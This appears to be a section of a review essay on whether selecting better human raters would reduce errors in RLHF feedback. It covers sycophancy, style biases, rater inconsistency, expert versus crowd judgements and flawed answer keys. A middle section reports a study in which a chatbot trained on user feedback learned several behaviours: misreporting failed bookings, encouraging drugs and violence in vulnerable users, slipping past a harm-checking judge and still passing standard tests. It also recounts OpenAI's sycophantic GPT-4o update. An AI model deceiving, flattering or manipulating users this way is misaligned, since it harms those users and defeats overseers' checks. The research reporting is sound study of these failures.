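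Hosking and colleagues combined the ratings for each output, so they can't tell whether confident wording misled nearly everyone a little or some people a lot. Their own check shows that the error isn't universal, because it also relied on human judgement. Any study that relies on careful people to expose a mistake assumes that careful people can avoid it. The checkers had unusual advantages, since they had designed the experiment and knew what to look for. Hosking and colleagues suggest that a curated pool of trained and motivated raters would at least partly solve the problem, but they didn't test one. Their participants all had perfect approval ratings from earlier paid tasks, so this common screening method was not enough.

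### Answers that agree with the user

Evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user comes largely from datasets that developers had already collected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) labelled features of the answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons, and estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices. People were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, and according to Shapira and colleagues this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

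In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the model that wrote the answers had been explicitly instructed to deceive. The test therefore shows that skilful flattery can persuade people, but it didn't measure how often raters encounter such flattery.

Later work suggests that the average preference for validating answers is smaller and less consistent than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets, including Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim deserves agreement. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. It also describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who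 found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be raters correctly rewarding a model for agreeing with someone who is right.

None of these results distinguishes between individual raters, and neither does the theory in Shapira and colleagues. Their measure of bias is based on the whole population's votes on each pair of answers, so it can't show which raters cast which votes.

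The reported bias favours whatever view the user has expressed, rather than one side of a debate. It can favour agreeing with a user who thinks a policy works and with one who thinks it fails. Recruiting equal numbers of raters from both camps would therefore not necessarily cancel it.

Shapira and colleagues also show that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose raters compare one correcting answer with each of ten agreeing ones. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of the comparisons, but the tenth agreeing answer is such blatant flattery that 99% of raters reject it. Each of the nine scores 0.41 higher than the correcting answer and the tenth scores 4.60 lower, so the agreeing answers score about 0.09 lower on average.

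That average offers little protection, because training can move towards the nine answers that raters like. Suppose the model agrees half the time before training and uses the ten agreeing answers equally often. After training at β = 5, it agrees 87% of the time. Ordinary raters already reject blatant flattery, so a selected group would have to do better than them on the plausible kind.

### Length, lists and flattery in reward models

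Critics also complain that raters reward style, such as long answers, lists and flattery, regardless of content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how far people and reward models share these preferences. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models on 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

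The reward models scored the list-formatted answer higher 89.5% of the time and the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The disagreement rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for lists, so people evidently liked the lists too. The reward models also chose flattering answers about as often as people did.

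The researchers looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 of the comparisons that had trained the reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, raters chose it nearly twice as often as the other answer (17.3% of all pairs against 9.1%). They chose the shorter answer slightly more often than the longer one (51.6% of pairs against 44.6%). Flattery made almost no difference. The chosen answer alone was sycophantic in 2.7% of pairs, and the rejected answer alone in 3.0%.

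Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies subtle patterns in human data. That explains the reward model's preference for lists well enough, but not its preference for length. Length had a correlation of −0.09 with people's preferences and +0.67 with the reward model's. The model turned a slight dislike into a strong liking instead of magnifying the raters' error, so better raters might not fix the problem. The preference for lists does come from raters, but it may be a matter of taste and not a mistake, if people find lists easier to read.

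This study doesn't report results for individual raters either. Three people judged each rewritten pair, and the researchers kept only the majority verdict. A bias that two of every three raters share would look the same in the results as one that all raters share.

A developer may not need different raters to correct biases that are this easy to name. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting sycophancy in a similar way, by lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Their method requires reliably detecting such agreement, which is hard when an answer only hints at it.

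These corrections make Yudkowsky's argument a little less bleak. If an error is regular enough for a model to learn, a developer may also be able to find it and subtract it. But somebody has to notice the error first, and the misleading arguments in the reading experiment had no single feature as easy to measure as length.

### Errors that come from working conditions

Many of the errors in the reading experiment probably came from the time limit. An ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes to read a passage of nearly 4,000 words. The raters had three minutes and used all of it, so they had to judge most of each argument without reading the text it was about.

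These errors can't be universal either, because QuALITY defines the correct answer as the one reached by a group of three to five people working without a time limit. Those people were not facing a persuasive case for the wrong answer, though, so more time might have helped the raters less than this suggests. Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed, so their experiment can't show how many errors a longer one would have removed.

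The programmers struggled partly because they lacked tests. They used about nine of the ten minutes they had for each program. When judging the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. A developer with the full set of APPS tests could catch the failing programs without hiring more discerning raters. Where no such tests exist, someone has to write them, and some people may well be better at this than others.

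Missing information can mislead a whole pool of raters in the same way, as the single camera did in the robot-hand experiment. If the interface doesn't show raters a source document, a confident tone may be the best evidence they have, and it would be unfair to call relying on it a flaw in human judgement. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters also look for shortcuts, and they can see fluency at a glance, whereas checking a fact takes work. Paying people to check facts might reduce this error throughout the pool, even among raters a selection test would have rejected.

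Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distressing work shifts raters' preferences. If they are right, such work would be another shared condition. They distinguish this shift from random noise and ordinary disagreement because it would depend on a rater's state at the time. It would be part of the average error described earlier.

The paper has not yet tested the hypothesis. It proposes doing so by looking in the outputs of public models for a particular emotional style, defined by features of wording, conversation and safety behaviour, but it hasn't yet shown that this style can be measured reliably. It also makes five testable predictions, though testing some of them requires data that only the laboratories have, and it draws no conclusions about how any particular model was trained.

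If the style appears in a model's outputs, it could come from stressed raters or from the text the model learned from. A more direct test would be to have the same raters judge the same pairs of answers after distressing work and after ordinary work. If their preferences changed, a developer might fix the problem with different shifts or more rest, without replacing anyone.

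## Errors that only some raters make

Comparisons on which raters disagree are a natural place to look for errors that only some raters make, but disagreement alone doesn't show which raters are wrong, or whether any of them are. A persuasive wrong answer can also win over most raters, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

When a comparison has a correct answer, disagreement between raters sets a lower limit on their error rate. If two raters choose different answers, exactly one of them is wrong. So if pairs of raters disagree on 30% of such comparisons, raters must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. The true rate could be much higher, because both raters can be wrong on the 70% where they agree. The calculation doesn't apply to comparisons that are a matter of taste.

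### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement by source: the material, the task or the rater. It also separates variation that follows a pattern from random variation, because a model can learn only the pattern. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as misunderstanding the instructions, from differing labels that are all valid.

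Two raters comparing a chatbot's answers might disagree because one of them is careless or missed an error that the other caught. The prompt might be too vague to show what the user wanted, or the raters might read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. They might also understand each other and still want different things. More discerning raters would help only with carelessness and missed errors, while vague prompts and criteria need better wording.

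Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common many of these causes are. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only combined verdicts. Excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause.

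| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out three further causes, which concern safety, the model's abilities and whether to refuse at all. A typical unclear prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model described itself as a robust server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input.

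Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their estimates of how common each cause is are rough, since they read at most 150 disagreements from each dataset and agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. But even if the estimates are off by half, differences of style still far outnumber disputes over errors.

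Multiplying the figures together shows that disputes involving an error in an answer make up 5–6% of all comparisons in each dataset. A developer could hope to gain from siding with the raters who noticed the error in roughly that share of comparisons. The share doesn't include errors that every rater missed, because those cause no disagreement.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight highly ranked reward models to look for mistakes in HH-RLHF, the public dataset in which Sharma and colleagues had studied sycophancy. On 7% of the pairs, all eight models contradicted the human label. Three people then judged 160 pairs again, 40 from each of four levels of agreement between the human label and the reward models, and explained their choices.

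When all eight reward models and most of the new readers disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed the disagreement to plain mislabelling in 64% of cases. In one example, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions, but the original rater preferred an answer that suggested board games again to one that offered dancing, hiking and cooking.

By contrast, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the cases where the three new readers disagreed with each other. More often, the readers had applied different criteria (29%), set different thresholds for the same criterion (37%) or judged answers to a question that depends on the user's tastes, such as where to travel (28%).

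Clear mistakes were therefore found mostly where other people agreed with each other but disagreed with the original rater. This is good evidence that such mistakes are rater-specific, since ordinary readers could see them by taking more care. But they form a small part of the dataset. The pairs on which all eight reward models disagreed with the original rater contribute at most about 4.5% of it, though there will be mistakes in other pairs too. The method also can't find errors that raters and reward models share, such as an excessive preference for lists.

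Some disagreements arise only because raters have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted two or more of the answers. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one person might date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. A rater who accepts both answers but must choose one isn't making a mistake by picking either.

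The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that people saw merit in several answers, because random acceptance would not produce coherent reasons.

Ordinary reward models lose most of the information about where raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual vote instead of the majority's. They then built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, which recognised disputed pairs better. A developer can use a wide spread to predict that raters will differ, but not to determine who is right.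 The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded disputed pairs. Excluding them removes differences of taste, along with any cases in which a careful minority caught an error.

### The same rater on another occasion

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, participants judged some pairs of answers in two separate sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had called one answer much better in the first session, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

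Suppose each person has a settled preference but picks the other answer by accident with probability $e$. The two sessions then match if she slips both times or neither time:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.2$$

Two different raters with identical preferences and the same rate of slips would also agree only 68% of the time, which is within the 63–77% range of agreement rates that Casper and colleagues collected from well-known RLHF projects. Much of the disagreement between raters could therefore be random slips by each rater rather than a lasting difference between better and worse judges. This noise is the $\varepsilon$ of the earlier decomposition, and a developer can reduce it by collecting more votes from the same pool. The comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks differed and, with a sample of 75, the 68% figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

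Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found something similar when they changed the format of the task. They had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of answers in two formats. In one, the students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose one or said they had no preference. Two students judged each pair, and the same two used both formats.

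A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by her own separate scores 60% of the time. Two different students choosing directly agreed with each other 59% of the time. In other words, students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with someone else within a format. (Both figures count "no preference" as a separate answer. Most of the mismatches involved it, and outright reversals were rarer.)

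The items that drew strong disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 means the same items. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the item. They may be right, but each student used each format only once, and ordinary slips would have moved some of the disagreements to other items even if students had repeated the same format.

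### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to argue that some ratings express no preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

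Ghafouri and colleagues looked for something similar in feedback on AI by searching two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. One was PRISM, in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' replies. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). A program measured how similar two prompts were in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues called a similar pair inconsistent if a person's scores for it differed by at least 15 points.

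By this definition, 136 of the 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The most striking examples are hard to explain as considered opinions. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of nearly the same request.

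The overall percentages should be treated with more caution, because many of the pairs weren't equivalent. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as near-identical prompts. In the rest, the person scored two different replies, and one may have been better. In an appendix, the rate is 55% for a far larger set of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

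The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which nearly all of the 100 people rated. The researchers thought that three of the pairs made equivalent requests and that the other four differed in how harmful they were. In one of those four, both prompts asked for stories about children tormenting a cat, but one asked for much more graphic detail. A person who scores the graphic version 20 points higher is paying attention, yet the pair counts as inconsistent. By the appendix's classification, this happened in 106 of the 240 cases.

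The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner estimate. People's scores for the two versions in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Part of this difference is shared across the pool. Raters as a whole scored one version of the reactor request 15 points higher than the other, so the wording seems to have moved many of them in the same direction. Replacing a few erratic raters would not remove this shared effect.

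Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, mostly because they saw no reason for anyone to hold a view on a greeting or a correct factual answer. They attributed another 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the next. Another 9% looked like inattention or confusion, including a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. The remaining case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

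The researchers acknowledge that these categories are their own interpretations, and nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. The distinction still matters for selection, because an inattentive rater is worth replacing, but replacing raters would not help if nobody has a real preference about replies to "Hello". In that case, a developer would do better to leave greetings out of the dataset.

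### Whether consistent raters are better raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters seems an obvious way to select a better group. To test what it would do, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme they then calculated

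$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected if the rater's prompts were grouped at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much her scores vary. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, and they varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

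The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore raise the average harm score as well as make the ratings more consistent.

Keeping only the more consistent raters would also change some verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Their headline figure is that 18.6% of verdicts reversed, but this may combine two results. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, which adds up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, filtering alone would reverse about 11%. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary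 dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, whose verdicts are the easiest to reverse.

None of this shows that the consistent raters were more accurate. Consistency is easiest at the ends of the scale. Someone who gives every prompt a 95 will never score two similar prompts 15 points apart. The seven pairs of prompts show the same effect. Eighty-nine percent of people were consistent on an innocuous pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where the average score was 6, but only 63% were consistent on a pair about reverse-engineering software, where the average was near 49.

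Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for people who give everything much the same score, but raters can still look consistent because they don't separate mild cases from severe ones. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from mild to horrific. One rater gives all five a score of 95 and gives 5 to the few harmless prompts elsewhere in the dataset. His inconsistency on the theme is zero. Another rater gives the five prompts 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, a variance of 450. If random groups of her scores have a variance of 800, her inconsistency is 0.56. She looks less reliable on this measure, though she may be better at telling mild cases from severe ones. This effect could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness.

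A rater who always rewards confident answers would also count as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. They leave open whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

They also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent, but age, education, politics, social media use and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Of the variation that remained, about 11% came from differences between raters and about 51% from differences between themes, calculated from the variances they report. Inconsistency therefore depends much more on what people are judging than on who they are, which limits how much a developer could gain by choosing more consistent raters. Li and colleagues similarly found that raters' traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in the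 harm scores themselves. A developer who wants consistent raters would have to test them directly, for instance by repeating items.

### When a model exploits a vulnerable minority

The errors of a few raters look fairly harmless when other people's votes can outweigh them, but less so if the model can identify who will rate its response. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' reactions. AI models simulated the users and also served as the judges.

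The training went in rounds.

1. Another AI model wrote thousands of opening situations, each with a user's background and a message. In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs.
2. The chatbot, a small language model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had already had safety training, replied.
3. An AI model playing the user rated the reply. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down.
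4. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first kind and fewer like the second, and then began again with the new version.

When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use, violence and theft. In a booking setting, it claimed the booking had gone through when the tool had failed without the user seeing it.

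The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement, while users whose backgrounds suggested independence rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and kept advising the rest properly. It could do this even when the backgrounds didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful encouragement.

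Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users prefer the harmful reply in 90% of comparisons, and everyone else prefers it in 10%. If the chatbot can recognise vulnerable users from the cues, then under the Bradley–Terry formula the harmful reply scores 2.20 higher than the good reply with them and 2.20 lower with everyone else. The chatbot therefore earns the most approval by giving vulnerable users the harmful reply and everyone else the good one.

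Now suppose the same people are anonymous raters whose choices train one reward model. The pool prefers the harmful reply in 11.6% of comparisons, so the model scores the good reply 2.03 higher. Removing the vulnerable raters would raise this lead only to 2.20. But if 40% of the pool were vulnerable, the lead would be 0.32, and removing those raters would again raise it to 2.20. Selecting raters for a pool therefore helps most when many of them, but not all, share a weakness.

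Williams and colleagues make the same point about paid raters. A model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit a weakness only if doing so raises its average rating across the whole pool. They note an exception when raters write the prompts themselves, because a rater's messages can reveal her opinions or her gullibility. The subject of a prompt could give similar clues if, for example, a developer always sent medical questions to the same few people. The model could then exploit a small group's weaknesses even in a large pool, but only on the prompts that group tends to judge.

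### Adding a stricter judge

It should be easy for an outsider to see that a chatbot shouldn't congratulate someone on taking drugs, even if the user likes the reply. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. Before each round of training, it checked the conversations that users had rewarded and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale on which anything above 2 was rejected. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do.

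The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If a user gave up the plan, the chatbot did not have to report that the tool had failed. The judge let many of these conversations through.

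The weakness was different in the therapy and political settings. The judge recognised and removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained, because it took the milder tendency in them further.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did no better. Even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The chatbot did score better on the standard tests, which could have led a developer to think the problem had gone away.

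The judge was more discerning than the users, and its veto removed errors that only the users made. The chatbot could still learn harmful replies that the judge also missed. A careful person might have noticed the odd remark about the weather, particularly if she could see that the booking tool had failed, but the experiment didn't test human judges.

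## Whether experts catch what other raters miss

In April 2025, OpenAI had careful human judges check an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Some of them sensed that something was wrong, but the company released it anyway, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, including a reward for replies that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

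Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff who knew the company's written principles for its models also spent a long time talking to the new version, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers it the company's biggest mistake in the affair.

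This is a good case for selecting raters. Sycophancy pleases the person it is aimed at, so users' average approval was bound to be a poor test for it. A few people who knew what the developer wanted did better. But OpenAI reports that these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. A rater who feels vaguely uneasy can lower an answer's score but can't tell the developer what to fix.

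*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in Khaleej Times, gives a different account. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and it never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the experts identified the error and OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight.

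Ordinary users noticed the problem too. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began withdrawing it on Monday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users reporting fawning answers even where nothing called for agreement. These users had no special expertise, but they had spent more time with the model. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a compliment that is welcome once may be tiresome after three days. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If this explanation is right, the thumbs-up data was partly wrong because people rated one reply at a time, and raters who judged longer stretches of conversation would have made fewer errors, whether or not they were experts.

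Another explanation is that only a minority of users noticed. An A/B test measures the average reaction, while complaints come from the users who are most annoyed. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them disliked the flattery, they would hardly have changed the average in a small test, but after the release they would have numbered five million. In that case the error was rater-specific, and a developer who had found some of those people beforehand could have learned from them. OpenAI's statements don't include a breakdown of users' reactions that would show which explanation is right.

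### Experts and other people on the same material

Expertise makes a large difference when a question has a right answer that few people know. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were meant to be hard even with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field, who had or were pursuing doctorates, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from outside the field could use the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, but they got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

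Time and tools therefore couldn't make up for missing knowledge, and neither could general ability, since the outsiders were highly educated too. For RLHF, this means that a developer needs chemists to judge chemistry and physicists to judge physics, rather than one group of clever people to judge everything. The gap is probably wider than it would be on everyday prompts, because the question writers aimed for questions that only specialists could answer. Choosing the better of two written answers may also be easier than finding the answer oneself.

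Many outputs have no answer key, which makes it harder to tell which raters are right. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and a larger number of crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions about the support, such as how far it validated the person's emotions. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd, though the paper's discussion gives an even lower figure of 0.20 for the experts and the crowd.

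The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding instead, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

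Combining several crowd workers' ratings didn't close the gap. An hour of training, given to the workers for one of the four sets of conversations, didn't close it either. This looks like an error that the average rater makes but a selected group could avoid.

But in one set of conversations, the support-seekers had also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. So the crowd judged quality better if it means how supported a person feels, while the experts did if it means following a theory of good support. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's ratings and the support-seekers'. The GPT-4o update is another reason not to rely too heavily on how pleased the recipient is. Even so, three experts who learned the same theory could agree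 and still be wrong about what comforts people.

A developer also has to be sure that the chosen experts have the relevant expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well different groups can tell whether "they" in a text refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. Locally recruited students reached 80.8%, although English was their second language and the crowd workers' first. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment platform's description of expertise in "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention.

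### Disagreement among experts

If experts disagree because some of them are better judges, a developer can select the better ones. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looks for the source of such disagreement in HealthBench, a test in which doctors decide whether AI models' answers to health questions meet written criteria. The doctor's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion accounts for 15.8%. The other 81.8% is specific to the case.

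The 2.4% means that few doctors are consistently stricter or more lenient than their colleagues, but their accuracy could still differ. A doctor who spots errors that her colleagues miss, and also recognises good answers that they wrongly reject, might approve as many answers as they do. Her better judgement would then appear in the case-specific 81.8% instead of in the doctors' share.

Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement among doctors. When a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 20% disagreement rate to 39%. Cases with genuine medical ambiguity produced no more disagreement than others. A developer could therefore make doctors' verdicts more consistent by giving them fuller case details, without replacing anyone. But the gain would be modest, because missing information explained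 only about 3% of the variation.

On more subjective questions, experts may not share a standard. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how well a small language model could reproduce the scores that nine experts had given business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Three of the experts were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. Without adaptation, the model gave one expert's exact score 34% of the time but another's only 2% of the time. After training on a few of each expert's scores, it matched them between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert.

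Lin and colleagues conclude that experts can apply different but equally reasonable standards, so no single expert standard may exist. That is plausible, but these figures compare each expert with the model, not with the other experts, so two experts could both be far from the model and still agree perfectly with each other. A 2% match is worse than guessing on any ordinary rating scale, which suggests that the expert and the model used different parts of the scale.

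The researchers also asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These changes aren't dramatic, and the sample may be very small, since eight scores would be enough to produce those percentages.

Their most useful finding for RLHF came from asking each expert to describe the criteria behind their scores. When the researchers adjusted the model using these descriptions as well as the expert's professional background, it was less accurate for seven of the nine experts than when they used the background alone. Perhaps experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have made up tidy reasons, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. The method of adjusting the model could also be at fault. If experts really can't explain their standards, a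 developer can't teach those standards to other raters through a manual and has to collect the experts' own labels. Some of OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they could say only that GPT-4o felt off.

### Whether ability protects against bias

Many of the errors described earlier come from how people reason, so knowing more chemistry won't make a rater less susceptible to flattery. Selecting more intelligent raters might help, but psychologists have found that intelligence offers limited protection against such errors.

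*Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) studied the bias blind spot, people's tendency to believe they are less biased than others. People who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and people with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the biases. The main result concerns how people see themselves, so able raters may still make fewer errors than others. But a developer shouldn't believe even bright raters who say that flattery doesn't work on them.

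In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues measured actual errors. They gave people a small table of results that was easy to misread, because the raw totals suggested the wrong conclusion and the right one required comparing proportions. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the researchers presented the same numbers as the effect of a gun control law on crime, these people mostly used their skill when the obvious reading went against their politics. As a result, the most numerate people were also the most politically divided. Later attempts to reproduce this effect of numeracy have had mixed results.

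If the effect is real, a clever rater's advantage may be limited to questions she doesn't care about. When she judges replies to her own opinions, she may just be better at finding reasons why the answer that agrees with her is correct. Having someone else rate the replies, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, might then help more than finding a cleverer rater.

### Answer keys that experts got wrong

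Experts who write tests for AI models work under much better conditions than most raters. They choose problems in their own field, take as long as they need and have colleagues check the result. Two well-known sets of such problems still contained many errors.

FrontierMath is a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. These figures cover the whole set, so they don't depend on which problems the reviewers chose to examine.

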